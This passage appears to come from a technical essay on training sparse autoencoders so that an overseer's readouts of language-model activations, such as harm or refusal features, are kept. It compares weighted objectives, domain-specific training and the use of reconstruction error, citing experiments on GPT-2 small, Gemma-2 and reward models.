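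A developer can change the order in which directions are kept by giving some tasks more weight. If each task depends on one direction, the objective keeps the hazard direction rather than the topic direction once hazard tasks have more than 3.92 times the weight of topic tasks. With weighted squared errors, the ratio would have to exceed 99. As in the indirect rate-distortion problem, the penalty now falls on errors about the state. But target weights don't provide a loss table, and the objective still counts changes in predictions that never cross the overseer's threshold.

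### What the decoder-preserving SAE kept

Deshpande first tested the new SAE on a declared task family, using artificial data in which the important features were weak. Compared with an SAE trained on squared error, it reduced distortion on these tasks by 25.3%, with lower distortion in all ten runs and no worse reconstruction error. Its distortion was also 18.8% lower than that of a version that gave all targets equal weight. The test used new combinations of the declared features, so it does not show that the benefit extends to tasks outside the family.

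For GPT-2 small, Deshpande used equally weighted random targets, which require no labels. Three SAEs with about 31 active features per token had 10.6% to 11.4% less distortion on new text than matched ordinary SAEs, and almost the same reconstruction error. A larger weight on the readout term reduced distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%. The extra calculation made each SAE training step about 21% slower, not counting the time to run the language model.

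The gain was an average over targets. The new SAE was clearly better on 67% to 69% of random targets, the ordinary SAE was clearly better on 9% to 10%, and neither was clearly better on the rest. A random target assigns an arbitrary number to each token, so few random targets resemble a question an overseer would ask. A developer who cares about one question, such as harm, should test that question directly.

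Although the new SAEs gave better readouts, their effect on GPT-2 small's behaviour was mixed. Patching in their reconstructions gave a KL divergence on web text 1% to 3% lower than with the ordinary SAEs. But accuracy on indirect object identification, the earlier task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", was also lower, by 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points.

The new SAE did not improve probes that use only a few features. On a matched pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes with five features had an AUC 0.0039 lower for the new SAE, averaged over 60 families of concepts. Probes on the whole code or the reconstruction did about equally well for both. This is only one pair, but the objective gives no reason to expect a different result, because it protects readouts that can use the whole reconstruction, while someone who reads five feature labels needs the information to be concentrated in those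 five features.

### Training on the domain that matters

Developers can also keep squared error as the training loss and change the training text. If the share of tokens with a harm feature rises from 0.1% to 5%, representing that feature reduces the SAE's average error by about 50 times as much. The SAE can still omit a feature that is always weak.

The training text also has to include contrasting cases, such as harmful and harmless requests. If every request is harmful, the harm feature is nearly constant, and the decoder's offset can reproduce it without using any entry of the code. The SAE would then add the harm feature to its reconstructions of harmless requests. Holding the topic constant, however, helps. If the first entry in the four-activation example is always 7, the second entry accounts for all the variance, so even training on squared error preserves it.

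In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma-2 models on about 195,000 medical questions with their answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size and recovered more of the model's loss. A linear map from the activation also predicted less of their remaining error, which suggests that they missed fewer linear features. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while example features from a general SAE were for the word "often" and forms of the verb "get".

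About 94% of the questions came from one collection of medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the text into a uniform format. Some of the gain may come from this uniformity, so the gain could be smaller on doctors' notes. They also did not measure what the SAEs lost outside medicine.

There is similar evidence on safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs had features for refusals when trained on chats but not when trained on ordinary pretraining text. But in the DeepMind study of harmful intent, further training on chats closed only about half the gap between few-feature probes and ordinary ones.

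In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned an SAE for a reward model, which learns to score answers by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained the SAE on 100 million tokens of general text, then on a smaller set of safety-related pairs. They took the features that differed most between preferred and rejected answers, kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety, and used those to score every pair. They then changed the training data based on these scores and trained new reward models.

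When Shi and colleagues scored preference pairs with a safety-tuned SAE, removing the lowest-scoring 4% raised a small reward model's result on a safety benchmark from 92.30 to 94.20. Removing 4% at random raised it to 92.97. With an SAE that had no safety tuning, the result fell to 90.27, though that SAE did slightly better than the tuned one when they removed 8% of the pairs. The difference was clearer when they reversed the preferences in the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs, which lowered the result to 83.11 with the tuned SAE and 91.08 with the untuned one. The tuned SAE was therefore much better at finding the pairs that mattered most. These experiments measure how useful the features are for selecting training data, not how much the code retains about whether an answer is safe.

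### Should a developer declare the decision in advance?

A surrogate built around declared decisions protects the concerns a developer already has but may lose ones nobody has thought of. For example, suppose the task family in Deshpande's objective consists of perpendicular targets of length 1, and D² is the weighted sum of their distortions. A target with weight ω then has a distortion of at most D²/ω. This limit is 100 times looser for a weight of 0.01 than for a weight of 1, and the objective doesn't limit the distortion of a target with zero weight.

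The objection is stronger if sparse codes are mainly useful for finding unexpected concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs have had negative results on tasks where the researcher names the concept first, such as detecting it or steering a model towards it, and positive results on tasks where the concept is what the researcher is trying to find, such as what makes people click on a headline. They suggest that auditors could use SAEs to discover unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs.

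There is also less need for a surrogate once the decision has been declared, because someone with labelled cases can fit a probe to the original activations. When Xiao and Wilson looked for the single best detector of each text label, a coordinate of the unprocessed representation beat the features of SAEs trained on that representation in all 18 settings. The remaining use for a tuned surrogate is to help an overseer who has to read the evidence as well as receive a score.

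But training on squared error also gives almost no weight to concerns with little variance. No choice of coordinates is neutral either, because the better choice depends on where a feature originates, and nobody knows that for features that haven't been found yet. Xiao and Wilson made artificial data with known features and trained SAEs with and without the output map's scaling. Removing the scaling raised the recovery score from 0.50 to 0.84 when the features originated before the scaling, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they originated in the scaled space.

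One could answer the objection by declaring a broad family of tasks. Weighting all targets equally gives every linear readout some protection, and on GPT-2 small it helped far more targets than it hurt. But it protects each known concern less well, as the results on artificial data showed. A mixture with extra weight on harm and a little on everything else would avoid zero weights, though the bound for an undeclared task would still be loose.

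The more convincing reply is to keep the reconstruction error. The code and the error e = h − ĥ together determine the activation exactly, so the surrogate limits what an overseer reads first but doesn't permanently discard any information. The error takes as many numbers to store as the activation, but a developer who keeps the prompts and the model's weights can recompute the error instead of storing it.

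Koriagin and colleagues used the error by freezing a general SAE, training a second SAE to predict its reconstruction error on text from a new domain, and adding the two outputs. The general SAE's features do not change, so protecting a new concern does not remove anything it already kept. The overseer has more features to read, but this seems better than retraining the SAE for each declared decision. The second SAE also needs no labels, so a developer could train one on errors from everyday use and check its features for anything unexpected. This may miss some things, since Engels and colleagues found that a linear map left much of the error unpredicted, and sparse features may not capture that part well either.

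The developer still needs a reason to look at the error. The error's length is a weak signal, because losing a fact that accounts for little of the variance barely changes it. When a new concern arises, the developer can collect labelled cases and fit one probe to the activations and another to the reconstructions. If the activation probe does clearly better on new cases, the developer has reason to train additional features on the error.
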